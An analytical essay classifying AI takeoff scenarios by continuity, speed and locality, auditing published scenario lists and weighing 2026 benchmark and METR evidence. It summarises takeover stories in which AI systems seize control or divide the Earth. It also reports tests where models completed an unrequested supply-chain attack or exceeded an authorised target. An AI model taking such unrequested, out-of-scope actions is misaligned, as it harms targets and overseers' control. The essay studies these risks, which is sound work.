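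A new method can also reach everybody quickly and then lead to no progress for years. A method may need little help to spread. According to Forethought, the announcement of OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, was enough to make such systems much easier to reproduce. It included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques for its R1 model. These examples are evidence of rapid spread, but not of a ten-year jump.

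A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that a plateau might follow because ideas in each field get harder to find. When researchers first succeed with a new capability, they make the easy improvements in a burst, and then progress levels off until another capability becomes possible. The commenter doubts that everybody would end up in the same place, since different groups start with different strengths. In such a takeoff, one group might lead in robotics and another in drug design, with nobody far ahead overall.

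Such bursts can disappear in an average. If an AI has 20 separate abilities and one of them gains 20 years' worth of progress in a day, the average gains one year's worth. The takeoff is jumpy only if a breakthrough improves many abilities together, or if the scorer has good reason to measure a single ability.

Plateaus also reduce the measured size of a jump, because AI Impacts subtracts the years since the last progress. A breakthrough worth 12 years of progress at the old pace scores zero if it follows a 12-year plateau. If a breakthrough worth 24 years arrives every 12 years, each scores 12 and counts as a jump, and progress averages twice its old pace. If the first such breakthrough brought AI to human level, the second could take it far beyond human ability 12 years later. That would be a takeoff, and if everybody could use both breakthroughs, it would be jumpy, slow and global.

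If a breakthrough gives everybody AI far beyond human ability and only its adoption is slow, the takeoff was jumpy, fast and global. If the plateau after the first breakthrough never ends, AI stays near human level and the takeoff remains unfinished. It also remains unfinished if each breakthrough makes AI superhuman in one narrow field and people still have to connect the results. Such breakthroughs are ordinary inventions, even if every one of them surprises people. A series of jumps is a takeoff when the later ones carry AI as a whole far beyond human ability.

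A jumpy, slow, global takeoff could turn into another kind during its plateaus. Human-level AI can help find the next breakthrough, so the second plateau may be much shorter than the first. Spare chips may also accumulate. If the stock grows by only 30 percent a year during an eight-year plateau, there will be eight times as many chips when the next method arrives, and everyone can use them to exploit it at once. Either change could make the takeoff jumpy, fast and global. If many small improvements fill the plateau instead, so that no later step is worth ten years of progress, the rest of the takeoff is smooth. If one project finds the next breakthrough and can keep it secret for years, which is difficult, the takeoff becomes jumpy, slow and local.

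## Counting the combinations that analysts have neglected

Hanson wrote a book about one kind of fast, global takeoff, but detailed scenarios of a discontinuous, slow and local one are hard to find. An audit can show whether such gaps follow a pattern. The auditor collects published lists of takeoff scenarios, classifies each scenario by continuity, speed and locality, and counts how many fall into each combination. Many scenarios specify only one or two of the three, so the auditor needs a rule for handling those.

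### Choosing the sample

Lists that compare several futures make the best sample, because writing one requires deciding which differences matter. This sample contains two tables of thinkers' views, seven stories about AI taking over the world, a textbook chapter, a think tank's scenarios, a taxonomy of outcomes, a policy review, a questionnaire, Forethought's three scenarios and a scheme that OpenAI published in 2023. It is a convenience sample and leaves out other lists.

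Each scenario counts once, even if several lists repeat it, because the count would otherwise partly measure how often people summarise the same scenario. For example, Yudkowsky's sudden local takeoff is in both tables and appears again among the takeover stories as the "brain in a box", but it counts as one entry.

Documents of unclear origin need tracing so that the same work isn't counted twice. *Definitions for Conditions*, a questionnaire about AI futures, has no named author or date. It probably belongs to *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), which the three published in the journal *Futures* in August 2023 and revised again as a preprint that November. Because this match is an inference, the sample lists the questionnaire under its own title and doesn't count the paper separately.

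### The coding rule

Two people who apply the rule separately should mostly get the same marks.

- A scenario is smooth if its author rules out a sudden jump or describes progress as gradual, and jumpy if the author describes a sudden break from earlier progress. The word "fast" proves neither.
- It is fast if the author gives a duration under two years and slow if the duration is longer. "Months" or "a very short period" counts as fast, and "years" counts as slow. A range that crosses the two-year line counts as "not stated", and so does the word "slow" by itself.
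- It is local if one project ends far ahead, and global if many organisations have comparable AI.
- If an answer would take a guess, the mark is "not stated", even when the auditor knows from the author's other writings what the answer probably is.
- Futures in which AI never gets far beyond human ability stay out.

A scenario's mark can depend entirely on drawing the line between fast and slow at two years. *Agreements Have a Clock* runs its model with a takeoff of 18 months and repeats the main results with one of 36 months. The first counts as fast and the second as slow, although the scenarios are otherwise the same. An auditor who drew the line at four years would mark both as fast.

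### What the lists leave out

The two tables of thinkers' views cover continuity and locality in much more detail than calendar time. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* has five rows, for Yudkowsky, Christiano, Kokotajlo, Hanson and Drexler, and no column for speed. Rice mentions clock time as a possible extra column but doubts that the real disagreement is about it. Only Kokotajlo's row combines a decisive strategic advantage with no discontinuity, and Rice notes that the row needs splitting because Kokotajlo has several scenarios in mind.

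Martin and Eth summarise the views of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and a sceptic in a table. Yudkowsky expects a discontinuity and concentrated AI, while the other three expect widely distributed AI and no discontinuity. Nobody in the table expects continuous progress with concentrated AI, or a discontinuity with distributed AI. The row for speed is about economic growth. Hanson's entry gives a doubling time of weeks to months but not the length of the takeoff, so the mark for speed is "not stated".

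The takeover stories have a similar gap. In three by Christiano and one by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, called Production Web, AI improves gradually and spreads through companies and governments until people have lost control. None of the four depends on a particular duration. In Critch's Flash Economy, by contrast, several AI systems become superintelligent within months after a breakthrough, which is slow enough for them to share their new abilities. They then divide the Earth and the space above it among themselves to avoid conflict. This is the sample's only complete example of a jumpy, fast and global takeoff.

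These five stories describe many AI systems taking over, but locality is about projects, and one company could own all the systems. This report counts the stories as global because the systems work throughout the economy. An auditor who required evidence about projects would mark the locality of all five as "not stated".

Lists that build futures from separate dimensions can also leave gaps. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, illustrates all four pairings of speed and continuity. It discusses polarity, its word for locality, separately, and leaves open whether its slow, discontinuous takeoff would have one winner or many. Its "slow" takeoff lasts "months or years", which falls on both sides of the two-year line. Its four curves come from Martin and Eth, who drew them to show whether an intelligence explosion happens, but the chapter relabels them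 as slow and fast. Under those labels, an explosion that begins only after ten years of ordinary progress would be misclassified.

*Definitions for Conditions* has more than a dozen dimensions, including speed and distribution, but it combines continuity with speed. Its slow takeoff lasts decades and is "incremental". Its two moderate takeoffs last from many months to several years, with "no sharp discontinuity", though both include unexpected capability jumps. It has no speed called fast, and the standard sudden takeoff appears under capability instead. A breakthrough that takes AI "from 0 to 100" appears under accelerants. A respondent who wanted to describe a jump followed by slow progress would have to choose answers that contradict each other.

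OpenAI's 2023 scheme combined takeoff speed with timelines, so AGI could come soon or late and the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. It leaves out continuity and locality, and sets no threshold in months between slow and fast.

Lists of outcomes usually classify them only by locality. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023) describes four. In the first, a single system gains a decisive advantage. In the second, politics or rivalry between systems prevents any one of them from gaining it. In the third, the "ecosystem", limits on performance leave many systems dependent on one another. In the fourth, AI stays below human level, so there is no takeoff. The ecosystem counts as a takeoff only if its members are superintelligent, which Takahashi treats as a possible version.

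The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes or no answer. It dropped "discontinuous take-off", which it defined as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month. Despite its name, this parameter measures speed. CFG kept "clear front-runner", which it defined as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. A year's lead is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster, so having a front-runner in this sense doesn't settle whether a takeoff is local.

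Labels can also change meaning within one document. In its list of parameters, CFG defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but in explaining which combinations it discarded, it defines the same lead as at least a year. An American developer with a narrow lead can't be the clear front-runner under the first definition, while any American front-runner has a "narrow" lead under the second.

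Of CFG's five scenario families, only Take-off clearly leads to superintelligence. CFG later gave it an additional ending in which developers are spread more widely around the world. That ending is global, and its continuity and speed are marked "not stated".

### The marks and the count

The policy review by Sarma and colleagues adds three positions on how fast capability grows after AI reaches human level. In the gradual one, progress is continuous and takes years. In the rapid one, automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks. In the third, bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory slow progress, so a decade or more may pass between AI that automates research and superintelligence. Forethought's gradual, bumpy and rapid scenarios complete the sample of 31 entries.

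| Entries | Number | Continuity | Speed | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's takeoff | 1 | Jumpy | Fast | Local |
| Flash Economy | 1 | Jumpy | Fast | Global |
| Forethought: gradual | 1 | Smooth | Slow | Global |
| Christiano, Hanson, Drexler, the sceptic, and four gradual takeover stories | 8 | Smooth | Not stated | Global |
| Kokotajlo's takeoff | 1 | Smooth | Not stated | Local |
| CeSIA: slow and continuous; two moderate speeds in the questionnaire | 3 | Smooth | Not stated | Not stated |
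| CeSIA: slow and discontinuous | 1 | Jumpy | Not stated | Not stated |
| CeSIA: fast and continuous | 1 | Smooth | Fast | Not stated |
| CeSIA: fast and discontinuous | 1 | Jumpy | Fast | Not stated |
| Sarma and colleagues: gradual; slow speed in the questionnaire | 2 | Smooth | Slow | Not stated |
| Sarma and colleagues: rapid; Forethought: rapid | 2 | Not stated | Fast | Not stated |
| Sarma and colleagues: bottleneck; Forethought: bumpy | 2 | Not stated | Slow | Not stated |
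| Takahashi: single winner | 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Local |
| Takahashi: rivalry and ecosystem; CFG: distributed Take-off | 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Global |
| CFG: original Take-off; OpenAI's slow and fast takeoffs | 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Of the 31 entries, 20 specify continuity, 16 specify locality and 11 specify speed. Only three specify all three. These lists specify speed least often, although "takeoff speed" is the usual name for the whole subject.

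Three entries are too few to compare eight combinations, so the next table adds two looser counts. The first includes entries that use "slow" or "fast" without giving a duration, and counts "soft" as "slow" because CeSIA reports that people use the two words interchangeably. The second includes an entry under a combination if it gives at least one of that combination's three answers and contradicts none of them, so one entry can count for several combinations.

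| Combination | All three answers stated | Accepting "slow" and "fast" as labels | Not contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, fast, local | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Smooth, fast, global | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Smooth, slow, local | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Smooth, slow, global | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| Jumpy, fast, local | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Jumpy, fast, global | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Jumpy, slow, local | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Jumpy, slow, global | 0 | 0 | 6 |

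High counts in the last column mostly reflect vague scenarios. Smooth, fast and global reaches 17 because the count includes eight smooth, global scenarios that give no duration, so it doesn't show that 17 authors had this combination in mind. The low counts are more informative, since a jumpy, slow and local takeoff fits only four entries even when every blank is treated as a match.

The entries also aren't independent. Christiano wrote three of the takeover stories and his own view is a fourth entry, so he accounts for half of the eight entries marked smooth and global with no duration. If the takeover stories were not marked for locality, the middle column's count would fall from seven to three, and the jumpy, fast and global combination would have no complete example. A second auditor should therefore mark the entries without seeing the first one's marks, and both should publish the cases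 where they disagree.

These figures also don't measure how likely a combination is or how well anyone has worked it out. Smooth, fast and local has two zeros, even though researchers have studied a software explosion inside one laboratory with equations, simulations and estimates from real data. They usually describe the feedback in detail but leave open who would win. Forethought's rapid scenario, for instance, could concentrate power in one company but doesn't have to.

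### Why the gaps are where they are

The middle column has four zeros, all for takeoffs that are continuous and fast or discontinuous and slow. One possible reason is that analysts conflate speed with continuity. At one point Sarma and colleagues define a slow takeoff as continuous and a fast one as discontinuous, which rules out those four combinations by definition. In their chapter on the causes of disagreement, they are more careful and distinguish Bostrom's definition from Christiano's.

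The match between the definition and the zeros is less impressive than it looks, because it partly results from how takeoffs are classified in the middle column. Every author who wrote "slow" but meant "smooth" is counted on the slow side. Hanson's takeoff, for example, counts as slow although the economy he describes could double every month. Critch's division of takeover stories has the same effect, since a story is "fast" if capability jumps and "slow" if progress is incremental.

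CeSIA's chapter reports that people use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably, but it treats speed and continuity as separate dimensions and so includes both neglected pairings, fast but continuous and slow but discontinuous. Loose use of the two words therefore explains much of the neglect of these pairings, but it doesn't explain why so few lists add locality as a third dimension.

Some gaps exist because authors list only the scenarios that somebody expects. Martin and Eth say that their scheme isn't exhaustive and covers outcomes that people who have seriously considered takeoff tend to find plausible. Each row of their table is a view, and each row of Rice's belongs to a thinker, so if no well-known thinker expects a jump followed by years of slow progress, neither table will include it, even if the idea is sound.

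Authors also leave out futures they find less useful to describe. CFG's nine parameters give 512 combinations. Applying the four exclusions in its published method literally leaves 210, and CFG reduced what remained to about ten storylines by grouping similar futures and asking which mattered most for policy. It left out futures with powerful open models that nobody badly misuses, and says the reason was not that they were unlikely. So if a set of scenarios omits a combination, that is weak evidence against the combination.

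The gaps could also exist because some combinations are implausible, and the compatibility check can test this. If authors avoided combinations they found hard to believe, those with the most strained pairs of answers should have the fewest entries. But smooth, slow and local has two strained pairs and one entry in the middle column, while smooth, fast and global has no strained pairs and no entry. Implausibility fits the lack of jumpy, slow and local takeoffs better, since a secret method would have to stay secret for years.

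An author's assumptions can also make a combination implausible from the start. Takahashi assumes that new technology spreads at a constant rate and that temporary imbalances of power even out. Under these assumptions, a slow takeoff will usually become global. Takahashi allows one exception, in which somebody gains a temporary advantage by chance and makes it decisive before the others catch up. Somebody who thinks states can block the spread of AI for decades would reject these assumptions, and with them much of the case against slow, local takeoffs.

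### Named often, planned for rarely

A combination can appear in many lists without anyone preparing for it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill wrote in March 2025 that their gradual and bumpy scenarios had received relatively little strategic thinking. In both, AI gets far beyond human ability only after long delays and industrial expansion. They also thought intelligence explosions that need better chips or more factories had received too little analysis. These are their judgements, not the results of a count, and Forethought has itself since published work on industrial growth.

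Their gradual scenario is smooth, slow and global, the most common combination in the count. Most of the other entries in that combination describe AI services or companies spreading through the economy, and few cover the mines, power stations and chip factories that a full-stack explosion needs. A ministry that prepared for a slow takeoff by planning how to retrain office workers might have no plan for an electricity shortage.

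The bumpy scenario is harder to classify. Its early software explosion is too small to count as a jump by the ten-year test, and power might be concentrated in one company during that burst but spread across many industries later. A government that had prepared only for a software explosion could mistake the slowdown for the end of the danger. A government that waited until factories mattered might find that the owner of the best software was already in the strongest position to bargain for them. Classifying a takeoff only at its end misses both mistakes, so an audit should also record whether locality changes along the way.

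### Which neglected combinations deserve work first

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has adequately prepared for. The ranking below also considers coherence, meaning how well a scenario's answers on continuity, speed and locality fit together. It covers four combinations and leaves out smooth, fast and local, which has a substantial literature but no complete entry in the count.

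| Rank | Combination | Coherence | Plausibility | Effect on preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smooth, fast, global | High, with no strained pairs | High if rivals accelerate together | Large |
| 2 | Smooth, slow, local | Low, with two strained pairs | Moderate for a bloc, low for a company | Large |
| 3 | Jumpy, slow, global | Moderate, with one strained pair that slowness eases | Fairly low | Moderate |
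| 4 | Jumpy, slow, local | Fairly low, with one strained pair | Low | Small |

The ratings are judgements, and the easiest to defend is the first place given to a smooth, fast and global takeoff. Plans for a runaway laboratory concentrate on the leader, and plans for a gradual takeoff depend on having years to respond, so neither would work in this case. Suppose that five laboratories are each a month apart in a takeoff lasting 18 months. If a government stops only the leader, the next laboratory reaches the same point a month later. Stopping the first four gains four months. To gain a year, the government has to stop all five and anyone else less than a year behind the leader, including those abroad. The rules for doing that, and inspectors who could check many sites at once, would have to be in place before the takeoff.

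The smooth, slow and local combination ranks second, even though its features fit together worst, because it could produce lasting dominance without any event that alarms people. In the earlier example of two economies that start equal, the leader gains only about 14 percent a year on the other. The important decisions would look like ordinary trade policy, such as renewing an export control or approving a merger. Governments outside the leading bloc have the most reason to study this case and might rank it first.

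A jumpy, slow and global takeoff would mainly affect the timing of preparation. Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing plans when AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or when it automates more than half of AI research. Such signals would probably arrive one after another in a smooth takeoff, but a shared breakthrough might bring several in the same week, after years with none. Governments would then need plans they could start immediately, and a reason to keep funding them through a long plateau. This combination ranks low because it requires large breakthroughs that everyone can use, followed by difficulties that even human-level AI can't quickly overcome.

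A jumpy, slow and local takeoff requires a breakthrough, a barrier to further progress and a secret kept for years. Considering it also adds little to existing plans. Inspections, whistleblower protection and better intelligence about secret projects would all help, but governments already need them for a jumpy, fast and local takeoff, which leaves much less time to use them. This combination would rank higher if somebody described a kind of method that rivals couldn't steal or rediscover within a decade.

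## Locating the present course of AI among the combinations

Nobody can yet observe a whole takeoff. Analysts have capability scores, task lengths and rankings up to November 2026, but fast growth in all of these is compatible with progress that levels off before AI gets far beyond human ability, so it can't show that a takeoff has begun. The measurements can still be evidence for some of the eight combinations over others if we compare each series with what we would expect to see before a smooth or jumpy, fast or slow, local or global takeoff.

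### A steady index and a test that shot up

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, according to Epoch AI. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI also reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with only 6 for non-reasoning models.

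Progress can speed up without a discontinuous jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 three months later. That gain equals about a year of progress at 6 points a year, so o1 arrived about nine months ahead of that pace. To pass AI Impacts' ten-year test at the current pace, a model would have to beat the previous record by more than 140 points, whereas the total rise from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 was about 40.

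The index might not be able to register a jump that large. Epoch AI built it because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which they no longer separate good models from better ones. The index would saturate too if a model got nearly everything right on all its benchmarks. So its steady rise is good evidence that no jump of even three or four years' progress has happened among public models, but weak evidence about whether one is coming.

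ARC-AGI-3 seems to show the opposite. It tests whether AI can learn to act in unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports best scores of 0.5 percent in March 2026, 30.2 percent in July and 62.7 percent in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 99.9 percent, but Astra reached that score with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. Only the 62.7 percent is therefore comparable with the earlier scores. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, called Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

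By AI Impacts' formula, the step was small. The record had risen by about 30 points in the four months before July. At that rate, Astra's further 32.5 points would have taken a little over four months. They took six weeks, which put the record about three months ahead of the earlier trend. This estimate is shaky because it rests on three scores.

A percentage score also has a floor and a ceiling, so steady improvement can look like a leap when a model passes through the middle of the range. Odds avoid this problem if we treat each score as a chance of success. The odds grew about threefold a month from March to July and about 2.7-fold a month from July to September, which is almost the same pace. Choosing the curve after seeing the scores is risky, but the calculation shows that the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent doesn't require a jump in ability.

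Cyber skills fall somewhere between the two. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that results on the institute's cyber tasks had moved above their earlier trend. Effects also appeared outside the laboratory. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). That spike partly reflects when Anthropic gave its partners access to the model.

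Some cyber results depend on what a model is inclined to do as well as what it can do, so they don't belong on a capability curve. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, it completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in OpenAI's own test of whether models go beyond an authorised target, Sol did so 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

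The series disagree mainly because they cover different abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, compared with 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. An average across fields can hide a sudden gain in one of them, and a single test can exaggerate it.

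They can also disagree because some observers can see models that others can't. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post, concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, progress looks like an acceleration instead. This resembles the earlier hypothetical case, where staff saw a steady climb and outsiders saw a leap.

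A new model that came out years ahead of trend on many separate measures would be evidence for "jumpy" progress, provided the laboratory's unreleased models didn't fill the gap. A rise from almost nothing to almost full marks on a single benchmark would be very weak evidence. Outsiders would see a real jump late. Anthropic finished training a model codenamed Model 3 in August or September, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. It released a variant of that model as Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the public waited between six weeks and three months.

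### How long the tasks are getting

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs to do the task. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days since 2024 but 131 days since 2023, and later estimates by Anthropic and others cluster around four months.

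These differences matter for the two-year line between fast and slow. As a rough illustration, suppose a takeoff lasted as long as horizons take to grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours), which is a fiftyfold increase, or about 5.6 doublings.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 36.3 months |
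| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 24.3 months |
| Later estimates | About 4 months | 8 times | 22.6 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 16.5 months |

Takeoff is slow under the first two trends and fast under the others. A working-year horizon also isn't the same as AI far beyond human ability, so the actual length of takeoff could be quite different.

Whether the recent pace will last is disputed. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Laboratories had been spending little on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so they could increase that spending very quickly. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of their computing budget, spending on it can't keep growing much faster than the budget.

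METR's tasks may not be able to test this prediction. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. A correction in March had already lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, its score depends on a few of the longest, so a further speedup in progress would be hard to distinguish from noise.

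Other tests are also becoming too easy to measure new models precisely. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks that a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but the model scores so close to full marks that it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. A forecast using data up to April 2026 showed horizons passing seven minutes by 2028 and reaching 30 by the end of the decade. If Astra's true figure is 30, it arrived more than three years ahead of that forecast, which is still well short of a ten-year jump.

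METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on pace since then. Its team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes most of the present acceleration to AI's help with research.

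That estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. One reason for the drop may be that Anthropic started slowly. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, lists the company's unusually low growth in 2023–2025 among the reasons METR might be overestimating the acceleration. A company that is catching up with its rivals shows faster growth even if the frontier advances no faster than before. METR might also be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen again recently.

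Doubling times that keep shrinking at several laboratories, on tasks long enough to measure, would be evidence for a fast takeoff. If growth instead fell back to its old rate while AI did more and more of the research, a slow takeoff would be more likely.

Revenue is a poor guide to whether AI progress is accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold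 in the third.

An acceleration can go on for months before outsiders learn of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR thinks it plausible that the models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, had already crossed their early-warning threshold. METR could assess this because Anthropic had invited it in, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

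### A close race in public

No model has led the Epoch index for long since GPT-4, which led for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leading model between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months.

The count overstates how often the lead passed between companies, because it includes OpenAI's o1 replacing its own o1-mini. Globaia, an undated site that uses Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories. Some changes may also be due to measurement error, since the confidence intervals of successive leaders often overlap. In September 2026, Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points, or seven and a half weeks at a rate of 14 points a year.

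The race was still close in November. On a different index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with about 62 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind with 60.

Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are not far behind either. Since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. Both figures can be right, even though 8 points would take almost seven months at 14 points a year, because the frontier moves in steps. For example, if a new closed model raised the top closed score from just below an open model's score to 8 points above it four months ago, the open model is now four months and 8 points behind.

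Public rankings leave out what laboratories keep to themselves, and in 2026 they kept back quite a lot. The cases aren't all alike:

- Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.
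- OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in September. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by 17 November.
- When Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic also had the newer Model 4, which it used only internally, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety documentation.

Restrictions of the first kind mostly affect who can use a model and how well outsiders can test it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the original Fable 5's safeguards routed roughly 8 percent of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' index to an older model. Outsiders couldn't test its unrestricted twin, Mythos 5, at all. A score obtained under such restrictions can understate the capabilities the laboratory has.

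Unreleased models matter more for locality, but only if one laboratory holds its models back longer than the others. Suppose two companies' public models are tied, but the first releases its models three months after training and the second after one month. The first is then two months ahead, which is 2.3 points at Epoch's rate, or 4.4 if that company is progressing 1.9 times as fast. If both waited three months, their unreleased models would be tied too.

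Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions is also evidence about locality. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that publishing what drives the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, rivals could copy the methods once they leaked, which favours a global takeoff, but they may not have them yet, which favours a local one.

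The most relevant evidence for a local takeoff would be a growing gap between the leading laboratory and the runner-up, measured over two visits by one evaluator with equal access to several laboratories. Anthropic has committed to embedded outside evaluators, so this comparison may become possible if other laboratories do the same. A new leader in a ranking should not change anyone's estimate of how local the takeoff will be. Neither should a laboratory's decision to restrict a model, since a company with close rivals might do so for the same safety reasons as one far ahead.

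Outsiders would learn of a growing lead when the leader released its model, so the delay would be at least the six weeks to three months that Mythos 5.2 took. The delay has no upper limit if the laboratory keeps its best models for its own research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI describing GPT-6.2 Astra as its first "externally released" model to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an internal model reached the threshold earlier.

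### One observation, eight probabilities

A forecaster can combine evidence like this with Bayes' rule:

updated probability = starting probability × likelihood / total

The likelihood is how probable the observation would be if the takeoff were of that kind, and the total is the sum of starting probability × likelihood over all eight kinds. The example below uses METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Its probabilities and likelihoods are all illustrative. The starting probabilities assume that a takeoff eventually happens and that the forecaster hasn't yet seen the finding. Continuity refers to what laboratory staff see, and locality refers to companies.

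| Combination | Starting probability (illustrative) | Likelihood (illustrative) | Updated probability (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, fast, local | 15% | 0.6 | 23.0% |
| Smooth, fast, global | 20% | 0.6 | 30.6% |
| Smooth, slow, local | 8% | 0.3 | 6.1% |
| Smooth, slow, global | 30% | 0.3 | 23.0% |
| Jumpy, fast, local | 8% | 0.3 | 6.1% |
| Jumpy, fast, global | 6% | 0.3 | 4.6% |
| Jumpy, slow, local | 3% | 0.2 | 1.5% |
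| Jumpy, slow, global | 10% | 0.2 | 5.1% |

The products add up to 0.392. For the first row, 0.15 × 0.6 is 0.09, and 0.09 / 0.392 is 23 percent.

The pace of progress is most likely to double during a smooth, fast takeoff, which should accelerate visibly on the way. A jump can come without any such warning. A slow takeoff could also include a doubling if research later ran into a shortage of chips or good ideas, so the likelihood of seeing one is lower but far from zero.

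In this example, the probability of a fast takeoff rises from 49 to 64 percent, and that of a smooth one from 73 to 83 percent. METR studied one company, so the example treats its findings as equally likely under local and global takeoffs. The probability of a local takeoff still rises from 34 to 37 percent, because the starting probabilities assume that a fast takeoff is more likely to be local than a slow one is. Evidence about speed can therefore change a forecaster's view of locality even if it contains no information about the runner-up.

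The result depends on how much one trusts the measurement. Someone who thinks Anthropic was mostly catching up would consider the same finding more likely in a slow takeoff. If its likelihood under the two smooth, slow combinations is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the products add up to 0.468 and the probability of a fast takeoff rises only to 54 percent.

Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR had already considered those estimates, so a forecaster who multiplied by a second likelihood for them, as if they were independent evidence, would be far too confident.
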